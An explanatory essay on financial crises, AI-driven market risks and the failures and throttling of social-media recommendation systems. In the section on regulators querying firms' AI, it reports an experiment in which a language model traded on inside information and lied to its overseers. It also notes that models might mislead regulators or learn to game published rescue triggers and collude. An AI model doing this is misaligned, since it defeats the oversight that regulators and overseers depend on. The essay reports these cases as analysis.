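Fast bank runs happened before banking apps existed. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, lost about $10 billion in deposits in early May 1984, when companies and foreign banks moved large sums electronically. Like Silicon Valley Bank, it had many large, uninsured depositors who followed the same news. A family with $5,000 in an insured account has little reason to run, even if an app makes it easy to withdraw the money.

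Even with banking apps, banks' main systems for large payments were still closed from Friday evening, which gave officials two days in which little money could leave. The Federal Reserve's lending facility didn't help SVB because the bank was unprepared to use it. SVB had not tested its borrowing arrangements with the Federal Reserve during the previous year, and it couldn't get enough collateral (assets that secure a loan) into place on Thursday night.

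### Rescues in 1998, 2008 and 2022

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, held about $125 billion of assets at the start of 1998 with less than $5 billion of capital. After Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August, investors worldwide moved to safer assets, and by late September the fund had lost about 90% of its capital. If it had failed, its lenders would all have tried to sell the same collateral. Each lender knew only its own exposure, and officials from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not see all of the fund's positions until they visited its office on Sunday 20 September. They then gathered the lenders in one building, and on Wednesday 14 firms agreed to take over the fund.

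Officials tried to repeat this when the investment bank Lehman Brothers was about to fail in September 2008. On Friday the 12th, they summoned the heads of Wall Street's biggest firms to the New York Fed. The firms were willing to finance Lehman's worst assets if somebody bought the rest. Barclays, a British bank, was the last potential buyer, but it could not guarantee Lehman's trades without a shareholder vote, and British regulators would not waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

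The next day, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that people treated much like a bank account, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of a dollar. Lehman's debt had made up only about 1% of its assets. Investors pulled roughly $300 billion out of similar funds within days. On 19 September the Treasury offered to guarantee money-market funds, and the withdrawals slowed. The Federal Reserve also helped by lending money to buy the funds' assets. The Treasury collected $1.2 billion in fees and never paid a claim, which is what the theory predicts when people believe a guarantee.

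The British crisis of 2022 was a fire sale. Many pension schemes had invested through funds that borrowed to buy UK government bonds, known as gilts. Gilt prices fell sharply after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on Friday 23 September. The funds had to give their lenders more collateral and sold gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further. On the evening of 27 September, fund managers warned the Bank of England that several funds were about to run out of capital. At 11 am the next day, the Bank announced it would buy long-dated gilts for 13 working days.

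Yields on 30-year gilts fell by about a percentage point that day, although the Bank bought only about £1 billion of bonds, so most of the fall came from its promise to buy more. The Bank had offered to spend up to £65 billion in total and spent £19.3 billion. It also kept to its deadline, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, publicly told the funds that they had three days left to raise more money.

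| Crisis | Time available | Who had to act | Tool | Direct public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM, 1998 | Five days from the fund's call to the New York Fed | 14 private firms, with Fed officials as hosts | $3.6 billion of private capital | None |
| Lehman and after, 2008 | A weekend for Lehman, then almost three weeks until Congress passed a rescue law | The Treasury, the Federal Reserve, Congress, Wall Street's chiefs and foreign regulators | Emergency loans, guarantees and new capital for banks | About $31 billion for the main rescue programme, by a congressional estimate |
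| UK gilts, 2022 | One night from the funds' warning | The Bank of England, with financial backing from the UK Treasury | A promise to buy bonds | None, as the Bank later sold them at a profit of £3.8 billion |

The last column leaves out damage to the economy, which can be far larger. *The global financial system in 2026* (Danielsson, 2026) puts the cost of the most severe financial crises at tens of per cent of a year's national output. The table suggests that how fast a rescue happens depends on how many parties have to agree. The Bank of England could act overnight because it could create the money itself, whereas Lehman's rescue needed consent from a regulator in another country. Three cases can't prove this, and the gilt market was a simpler problem than a whole banking system.

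### Where AI failures resemble a run

Automated systems share the features that made these crises spread. Leverage can force a program to sell after a loss, just as it forced the gilt funds to sell. Links between firms can stay hidden until a failure reveals them, as LTCM's did. According to Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), the top three providers account for 44% of the AI models that UK firms get from third parties, which means many firms are linked through a shared supplier.

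Moving first also brings the same advantage. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively, according to Danielsson. A program that learned from this episode would sell sooner.

He adds that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 but care most about survival on the remaining one. A bank could therefore spend three years testing an AI system that manages its cash, see only sensible behaviour, and still not know what the system would do in a run. This matters because the departments that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users of AI, he writes.

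### Where the resemblance ends

The first difference is time. In Danielsson's rough timetable, programs react within seconds, firms withdraw funding over minutes to hours, lenders demand more collateral over hours to days, and officials respond over days to weeks. He gives no measurements to support it, and the Bank of England responded faster than that in 2022. But the Bank had a night to act, while most of the forced sales in the October 2025 crypto cascade went through Hyperliquid's order book in half an hour.

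Some markets also stay open on weekends. Circle, which issues the digital coin USDC and promises to redeem each coin for a dollar, had $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves at SVB. Holders could have lost at most about 8 cents per coin on those deposits. Yet on Saturday 11 March 2023, with the banks closed and crypto markets open, USDC fell below 88 cents. It recovered after the Sunday announcement, so the guarantee worked here too, but anyone who had sold on Saturday had already taken the loss.

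A convincing fake could set off a run before officials know anything is wrong. Danielsson gives the example of a deepfake, an AI-made video or recording, that falsely shows a bank is failing. A deposit guarantee could still calm insured depositors, because it protects them whether or not the video is real. Large uninsured depositors would still have a reason to withdraw their money before checking.

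Money also doesn't repair software. If Knight Capital's router had still been running when investors rescued the firm, it would have kept losing the new money. In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell held a closed-door meeting with the heads of major American banks. Funcas connects the meeting to Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that Bailey warned could expose cyber risks on a large scale. The group was much the same as in 2008, but lending to a bank doesn't fix a flaw in its code.

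But a software failure can cause a loss of confidence, and then the old tools matter again. Danielsson points out that in a crisis, people may take a missing payment as a sign that the bank is broke. The same outage might be only a nuisance on a calm day. If the outage hits the payment system itself, a central bank may be unable to deliver the money it is willing to lend.

A central bank can stop a run because it can create as much of its own currency as frightened people want. Social media has no equivalent institution that can stop people from sharing a false rumour. A denial from a trusted source, such as the White House's in 2013, comes closest. Crypto exchanges are in between, since a backstop like Hyperliquid's helps only until its money runs out.

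### Central-bank help without a meeting

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that a committee would respond too late to a crisis sped up by AI. They add that requiring human approval could even make a crisis more likely. If a bank's AI predicts that official help will be slow, its safest move is to sell before anyone else does. The events of 2022 partly support this, since prices recovered on the promise of official purchases, but the investors who reacted then were mostly people.

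Their main proposal is the kind of automatic central-bank support that Danielsson favours over stopping sellers, with a threshold published in advance. Banks, and possibly other firms that are important in a key market, could draw cash or securities. The central bank would set the collateral in advance and lend less than it is worth, a reduction called a haircut. With a 20% haircut, a firm gets 80 for bonds worth 100, so the bonds can lose a fifth of their value before the central bank is exposed to a loss.

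A 2025 note for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics suggests that existing safety rules may underestimate how fast money can be withdrawn. One international rule requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of outflows in a period of stress. The note warns that this rule may protect banks less once AI manages their cash. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not subject to the full rule, lost a quarter of its deposits in a day, and AI played no part in the run.

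The second proposal is a direct link between the authorities' AI systems and those of private firms. An official system could query each firm's AI about how it would respond if gilt prices fell by 5%. Suppose ten firms' systems each report that they would sell £2 billion. Each sale looks manageable to the firm, but the regulator can see the £20 billion total. It can then estimate how far prices would fall, query the firms' systems again at the lower price, and repeat this until the selling stops or grows out of control. It could also test possible rescues the same way.

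The authorities would need their own AI for this. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that most can't afford to build a leading model and would have to hire suppliers, preferably in their own country. Laws often forbid authorities to share confidential data, so Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning, in which each authority trains a common model on its own computers and shares only the resulting internal values. In the most ambitious version, the official AI would monitor the market, test responses in a crisis and carry out the best one, automatically or with a person supervising.

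### The case against a published trigger

A promised rescue encourages risk-taking, an effect economists call moral hazard. Suppose a fund's lenders think an asset could fall by 30%, so they require $30 of capital for every $100 of assets. If the central bank promises to buy once the price has fallen by 10%, they may accept $10, and a fund with $30 of capital can hold $300 in assets. If the central bank then fails to hold the price and it falls by 30%, the fund loses $90, three times its capital.

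Danielsson notes that central banks prefer to keep firms guessing about whether help will come. The uncertainty discourages firms from relying on a rescue, but it also gives them a reason to run. The usual compromise is to lend freely against good collateral at a high interest rate, as the journalist Walter Bagehot described in *Lombard Street* (1873). The high rate and a "haircut", which means lending less than the collateral is worth, make borrowing unattractive on ordinary days. These terms are less of a deterrent when the central bank buys assets outright.

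Firms could also learn to set off the trigger. If purchases start at a price of 90 and the price is 91, a firm with a huge holding might sell a little to push it to 90, then sell the rest to the central bank without driving the price any lower. An AI could find such a strategy without anyone intending it, as the simulated traders found ways to collude. Danielsson himself warns that fixed rules, which would include a published threshold, are a good target for AI to work around. Using several indicators, or an average over several minutes, would make the trigger harder to manipulate but slower to respond.

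The weakness of the direct links is that their answers may be wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024) in which a language model, told to obey securities law and maximise profits, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. A model might mislead a regulator's system too, or a firm might connect a better-behaved model than the one it trades with. Even honest answers would be guesses about a crisis unlike any in the training data.

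Regulators' AI might share the blind spots it is supposed to find. Danielsson warns that if regulators and firms rent the same few models, nobody will see a weakness that those models miss, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Federated learning may also protect data less than he and Uthemann claim. They write that recovering the original data from the shared values is practically impossible, but Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that the updates exchanged during training can sometimes reveal that data.

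A broader objection is that authorities shouldn't fight every crisis. Danielsson compares doing so to the old American policy of putting out every forest fire, which let undergrowth build up until some fires became too big to control. He thinks the decision to protect SVB's depositors suggests that authorities now fight all crises, even though the bank's shareholders lost everything and its managers lost their jobs. Each rescue can also use up money and credibility that authorities would need in a worse crisis. An automatic facility with too low a threshold would make this problem worse.

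In January 2025, the Bank of England opened applications for a facility that lets pension funds, insurers and the kind of funds that failed in 2022 borrow cash against gilts during severe market trouble. Firms sign up and arrange their collateral beforehand, which SVB had neglected to do. Doing much of the preparation in advance shortens the time to halt, but people at the Bank must still decide to activate the facility before firms can borrow.

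## How recommendation systems fail

Failures in recommendation systems are harder to notice than bank runs. A bank facing a run has to replace the money its customers withdraw, but a recommendation system can fail for months while its servers run normally and people keep scrolling. Sometimes the cause is a fault, where the system does something nobody intended. In other cases the system works as planned, but its designers gave it the wrong goal. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had both kinds of failure and took longer to deal with the wrong goal.

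### How X builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Researchers complained that the January release left out much of what they needed. X published more in May and August, and outside researchers independently trained and ran the scoring model before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026).

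When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. They come from two main sources, according to the description X (2026) published with the May code. The first is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is a model that turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The software then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

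A second model, built on the same design as the chatbot Grok, takes in what the user has liked, replied to and shared. For each candidate, it predicts how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about 60 such predictions. The software combines them into a score:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability).

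People at X choose the weights. The August code included these:

| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The full list comes from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing agency Foreground Digital. The blogger and Social Media Today give the same values for copied links and replies.

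The software then multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. If an author has several posts among the candidates, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. The 50 posts with the highest scores go through a final check for spam, gore and other banned material, and the user gets 35 of them.

X says it has replaced every hand-made rule about which features make a post relevant with a model. But the feed's ranking still depends on weights stored as ordinary numbers in a file, and an engineer can change which kinds of posts it promotes by editing one of them.

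### Changing one weight

Suppose a user follows the authors of two posts, and neither author follows them back. Post A is a holiday photo and post B is an insult aimed at a politician. The model predicts a 20% chance that the user will like A and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. For B, both chances are 4%. Leaving out the other predictions, the scores are:

| | Reply weight of 5 | Reply weight of 1 |
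|---|---|---|
| Post A (photo) | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Post B (insult) | 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.22 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.06 |

For the same user and posts, the insult ranks first with the August reply weight, and the photo ranks first with the lower one. The order flips at a reply weight of about 2.7.

Negative weights can also change the ranking. At a reply weight of 5, a chance of about 3 in 10,000 that the user would report B is enough to put A back on top. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, and that rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the score. Some people were therefore wrong to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure they got by dividing the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5).

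Companies change these numbers often. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a reply was worth 27 retweets in Twitter's 2023 code. In the August 2026 code, it is worth five reposts. The comparison is rough because the models that make the predictions have also changed. Even the August weights may be out of date. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two more changes that would make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies.

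### Where the feedback enters

Users can only reply to posts they see, so the ranking partly determines the behaviour that the model is later trained on. The quickest feedback loop runs through the user's own history. If a user replies to a post, the model uses that reply in its next predictions, and similar posts may rise in the feed without any retraining.

Retraining creates a slower feedback loop because developers update a model with records of what users did, and users could respond only to what the old model showed them. If the old model wrongly predicts that someone will ignore posts about chess, it shows them none, so the new records contain no evidence of the mistake. X tries to limit a related problem by sometimes moving a little-seen post from a small account up to around fifteenth place in the feed.

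The branching ratio applies here too. In a hypothetical case, a user replies to one in ten of the insulting posts they see, and each reply brings six more into their feed. Each insulting post then leads to 0.6 more on average, so the user sees 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as many as they otherwise would have. If each reply brings nine more, they see ten times as many. Because of this feedback, nobody can work out a post's reach from its score. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University pointed out that the posts' reach might have grown by a factor of less than two or more than four.

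In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of loop in real feeds. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Posts from accounts they had chosen to follow tended to match their values, while posts that the ranking pushed up tended to conflict with those values.

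Epstein and colleagues think replies are the main reason. Users mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they also replied to posts that angered them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the ranking seemed to learn disproportionately from them. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein says the reasons need more research.

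The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the change in anyone's feed, and it predates the current ranking model. People may also have good reasons to read and answer opinions they reject. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) acknowledges that a feed built around users' stated values might do little more than reflect their tastes.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agrees with much of this diagnosis. In August he wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that X knew it. He added that a month earlier X had given that prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost in the published code is smaller. When two people follow each other, the code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. In the example,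 if the author of the holiday photo followed the user back, post A would score 0.30 and rank above the insult. So the fix could work, but Bier published no data, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) says the reporter's own feed suggested otherwise.

People who write posts create a third feedback loop. They see which posts do well and write more like them, which changes what the system can recommend to everybody, including users who have never replied to an insult. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that populists gain from this because insults and disinformation draw quick reactions, and that nobody at X needs to write a political preference into the code. This is a plausible explanation of how a bias could arise, but it doesn't establish how large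 the bias is.

### Two faults at Meta

In October 2021, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The ranking software was supposed to push down these posts, which outside fact-checkers had reviewed, but it gave them more distribution instead. Views rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report obtained by Heath (2022, *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*). The engineers called it a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible "integrity risks". That figure is the share of views the fault could have affected, not the share that were harmful.

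Such a fault can be almost invisible from outside. Suppose fact-checkers rate post B false, and the software should multiply its score by 0.3. That would lower the score from 0.22 to about 0.07, well below the photo's 0.15. If the software skips that step, B goes back to the top, and the user sees an ordinary feed. The skipped step would cause no crash or error message. The public accounts don't explain what went wrong inside Facebook.

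The engineers couldn't find the cause. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the surge died down after a few weeks and then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after they first noticed the surge. A fault that comes and goes is hard to trace, and each quiet spell makes the search seem less urgent. Meta played down the harm, saying that the problems it had detected on five occasions coincided with small, temporary rises in its internal measures.

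The details of the Facebook fault fit the weak form of the claim better than the strong form, which Carpenter (2022) put in the headline *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. Meta said that the fault did not affect its ability to delete posts that broke its rules, so it still had a working control. But many false posts break no rule, and deleting them all would have meant censoring material that Facebook had decided to allow. The engineers' other option was to keep looking for the cause while the feed stayed on, much as Knight Capital's engineers did with their router.

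In late February 2025, a fault in Instagram filled users' Reels, the app's short videos, with footage of people being beaten or killed. This happened even to some users who had set the app's filter for sensitive content to its strictest level. PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025) reported that some of the videos had millions of views and that Instagram would not disclose the scale of the problem.

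Clare Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* dates the complaints about violent Reels videos to Tuesday 25 February, while CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* dates them to Wednesday. On Thursday Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error, but did not explain the cause. The announced fix therefore came about one or two days after the first public complaints. Nobody outside Meta knows when the fault began, so it could have lasted longer.

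Instagram's users complained about its fault themselves, whereas the Facebook fault became public only when Heath obtained the internal report. This is probably because a video of a killing is obviously out of place in a feed, while a false news story can look ordinary. Anyone who relies on complaints to detect faults could therefore miss one like Facebook's.

After the fault was fixed, the videos still had an audience, and people still made money from it. Between February and April 2025, CBS News found more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted real violence as short meme videos. Gambling sites, crypto apps and other advertisers that Meta bans were paying these accounts to place promotions among the violent videos. The people running the accounts had adapted to what attracts views, and they had that incentive with or without the software error.

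### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". It would favour posts that got friends and family talking over articles and videos that people took in passively. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and presented this as worthwhile for the sake of their well-being. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on leaked documents to report that the company was also worried because users were commenting and sharing less.

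Staff turned the goal into a point system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a long comment 30, whether or not the comment was friendly. They adjusted the points for how close the people were to each other.

Facebook's researchers later warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political posts and news. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new ranking had led them to post more negative content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

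This is direct evidence that authors adapt, though the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That is true of the United States, but the researchers argued only that the ranking rewarded angry material, which could be true even if the anger had other causes.

From 2017 Facebook gave the "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts that attracted the reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (The Washington Post, 2021) that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook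 did not fall. The correction worked, but it came about three years after Facebook introduced the weight.

### Why a wrong goal sets off no alarm

Facebook's engineers could recognise the 2021 fault because posts that fact-checkers had rejected were supposed to get fewer views and were getting more. Staff could have written an automatic alarm for that. There was no such mismatch to look for after the 2018 change. The company wanted more comments, and a feed full of arguments produces them, so the figures that managers watched could improve while the feed got worse.

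An alarm on sudden jumps would not have helped much either. Authors took months to learn what the new ranking rewarded, so the feed got worse gradually. An alarm sensitive enough to catch such a slow change would also go off during a World Cup final or an earthquake, when people have good reasons to comment more than usual.

Platforms normally test a ranking change by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. This measures well how readers respond to existing posts, but it largely misses how authors respond, because both groups read the same authors. If a newspaper starts writing angrier headlines to suit the new ranking, users on the old ranking see those headlines too, so the comparison understates the change's effect.

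A wrong goal is therefore easier to trace than a fault, but harder to recognise and agree to fix. Engineers quickly agreed that something was wrong in 2021, then spent months searching for the cause. The cause of the 2018 problem was a list of weights that anyone on the team could edit, and most of the time went on establishing that there was a problem and agreeing to accept the drawbacks of fixing it. In spring 2020, Facebook stopped using expected reshares to promote posts about politics and health. According to the documents that Hagey and Horwitz examined, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce interactions.

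### Accounts run by AI

An account run by an AI agent can take part in these loops by writing posts to suit the published weights and by supplying replies and reposts. On X, a fake reply doesn't directly raise a post's score, because the score depends on predictions about each viewer. But it may draw real people into an argument, and large-scale fake activity could distort the data developers use to train the next model.

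Nobody has a reliable count of social media accounts run by AI agents. Meta estimated that about 3% of Facebook's monthly users in early 2025 were fake, but that figure does not separate AI agents from simple scripts or from people running several accounts. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, 2023) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to promote suspicious websites and reply to one another. Yang and Menczer found the network because some of the accounts had accidentally posted refusals in which the chatbot described itself as an AI language model, so their method would have missed the network if its operator had filtered out those posts.

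In the best-known test of how AI accounts can affect real users, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. The experiment ran for several months from late 2024, and some of the accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after the scandal that followed, the researchers decided not to publish, so the result was never peer reviewed. The forum's members had also asked to be persuaded, and a researcher checked each comment before it was posted. The experiment is fair evidence that AI comments can pass as human and sometimes persuade, but it did not test agents that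 coordinate with one another or try to influence a ranking.

Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed to have 1.5 million of them. Some of their posts, including apparent plans to hide from humans, spread widely on other platforms. The security company Wiz then found an exposed database showing that about 17,000 people were behind the accounts, an average of nearly 90 agents each, which is good evidence of how easily one person can create many accounts. The site also had no way to check that a post came from an agent. A person could have written any of the alarming posts, so they are weak evidence of what agents would do by themselves.

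The larger fears are still forecasts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, 2026) predicts that one operator could soon direct thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, vary their wording and adjust to how people respond. Together, these personas could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. Each step is plausible given what current agents can do, but the paper contains no measurements of a real swarm. If the personas behaved as predicted, they would also avoid the repeated phrases and clumsy mistakes that have helped investigators catch such networks so far. A platform that waited for proof of coordination before slowing the spread of their posts might act too late.

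## Ways to slow or reset a feed

A platform can slow a post without knowing whether it is true or who is behind it. This helps against a swarm of AI accounts whose operator has left no proof of coordination, and against a rumour that nobody has had time to check. Such measures can act on the person sharing, the ranking or the whole feed, and most of them reduce spread while they are in use. It is less clear whether companies will keep them in place long enough, or whether anything returns to its earlier state afterwards.

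### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp slows the spread of messages by limiting forwarding, because encryption prevents the company from reading messages and slowing them by their content. In 2018, after rumours about child kidnappers had led to lynchings in India, WhatsApp stopped users there from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once. It extended the limit to the rest of the world in January 2019. In April 2020, it set a stricter limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been through a chain of five or more forwards. A counter travels with the message, so the phone can apply the rule by itself.

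The single-chat rule blocks 80% of transmissions if everyone who passes on such a message would otherwise have sent it to five chats. That would end any cascade with a ratio below 5. But users can still forward the message to more chats one at a time, so the rule only makes mass forwarding more tedious. In 2020 WhatsApp reported, using figures that nobody outside the company can check, that the earlier limit had cut forwarding by about 25% and that the new one had cut the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%.

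In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues simulated the five-chat limit with data from public WhatsApp groups. The limit delayed messages considerably, but the most viral ones still spread. The delay is useful if someone acts during it, for instance by publishing a denial.

### Prompts before sharing

In 2020, Twitter began asking users who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. It reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often. Shortly before the American election, it also showed a comment box before every retweet, hoping people would think about what they were passing on. But 45% of the tweets with added comments contained a single word of agreement, and Twitter dropped the box in December.

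But retweets and quote tweets together had fallen by 20%. The box failed to make people thoughtful, but it worked rather well as a brake, because the extra tap reduced sharing of good and bad posts alike. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) found the same pattern in a simulation. Making sharing harder reduced the number of posts but did not improve their quality unless users also learned to recognise good ones.

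Prompts about accuracy are more selective. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 experiments in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022) and found that the prompts made people about 10% less willing to share false headlines, though the experiments mostly measured what people said in surveys they would share. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022), which models several ways to slow the spread of vaccine posts, also uses 10% as the experimental estimate, with 40% as an optimistic upper bound. It warns that prompts may lose their effect as people get used to them.

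### Lower ranking and pauses for review

A platform can also leave a post up but lower its ranking score. Twitter told Congress that doing this to labelled tweets and hashtags cut their views by 40% in the week of the 2020 election and by about 80% by mid-December. The figures come from a leaked draft by staff of the House of Representatives' January 6th Select Committee (2023), which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

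This kind of brake can be applied only after a person or a system has identified the post. Twitter's median time to label a misleading tweet was 2 hours and 28 minutes. An audience that doubles every half hour grows about thirtyfold in that time. Twitter also put warning screens over some tweets, and before election week, about half of the views of these tweets happened before Twitter added the screen.

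Ranking content lower also works only while the platform keeps that setting in place. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that Facebook's long reduction in news affected low-quality sources especially strongly. When Facebook ended the reduction in 2025, reactions to news rose again, with the largest rise for low-quality sources.

A virality circuit breaker addresses the delay by slowing the spread of content first and judging it later. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* models a version in which a post can collect only a fixed number of reactions until a moderator approves it. Facebook's own version in 2020 stopped the feed from boosting links to new or unknown websites that might contain misinformation. Facebook started with a high threshold on 9 October and cut it to a quarter of that level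 two weeks later. There is no published figure for the effect of this breaker alone.

A pause will also slow true stories. On 14 October 2020 the New York Post published material from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Facebook reduced the story's distribution while it waited for fact-checkers, in case the material was Russian disinformation. Mark Zuckerberg later recalled that this lasted five to seven days, less than three weeks before the election. Restoring the story's ranking afterwards could not recover the readers it may have lost in that time. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it.

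### Several weak brakes together

Suppose each share of a rumour leads to 1.5 more. A prompt that blocks 20% of shares cuts that number to 1.2, so the rumour keeps growing. Ranking the rumour lower, which blocks 15%, or limiting forwarding, which blocks 10%, would also fail alone. If all three are used and act independently, the number falls to 1.5 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.92, and the rumour dies out.

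Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested this idea on real data in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022). They fitted a model borrowed from epidemiology to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 election. In the model, the number of new tweets about a story depends on the size of the audience that earlier ones reached, and interest fades with time. They then simulated how the same stories would spread under interventions including removal, circuit breakers, prompts and bans on repeat offenders. The usual proposals did too little when used alone at realistic strength, but a moderate combination cut total engagement by roughly half.

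The estimate assumes that users don't respond by moving to another platform, rewording a banned claim or opening a second account. It also covers only Twitter, and the platform has to identify the right posts before it can remove them. An estimate of half is therefore probably optimistic for a movement with determined organisers, such as the one Facebook faced in the same election.

### Facebook's emergency measures

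A break-glass measure is a temporary emergency change to a platform's ranking or sharing rules. Facebook's Civic Integrity team prepared 63 of them for the 2020 election. The company's public policy staff had the final say over the team's work, and according to the January 6th Select Committee draft, the measures met resistance before Zuckerberg and other executives agreed to them. A few days after the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's secret quality scores for news publishers.

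The draft gives dates for 12 of the measures, and for a limit on invitations to groups. These are some of them:

| Measure | Started | Lifted | Restored | Lifted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank probable hate speech and incitement lower, in proportion to the software's confidence | 20–29 October | 3 December | After 6 January | 25 January |
| Virality circuit breaker for links to unknown websites | 9 October | 10 December | No restart listed | |
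| Rank high-quality news publishers higher and low-quality ones lower | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |
| Rank posts with voter-fraud keywords lower | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for a different false claim | 30 January |
| Limit each user's invitations to a group to 100 a day | Mid-October | 16 December | After 6 January | Date not given |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | Never | | |

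By early December, Facebook's indicators of violent incitement had returned to their pre-election level, and the company set 8 December as the target for lifting measures. According to the draft, Facebook lifted at least 34 of the 63 measures, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported as many as 22. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections until Georgia's runoff on 5 January, but managers refused because they meant the measures for national events. Staff also accidentally switched off three measures early and decided that restoring them wasn't worth the risk.

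The indicators had fallen while the measures were in place, so they couldn't show what would happen once the measures were lifted. Facebook could have lifted them in a few states first and compared the results. It did make gradual reductions in early December, but it went from 75% to 50% to 25% within about a week, which left little time to learn anything.

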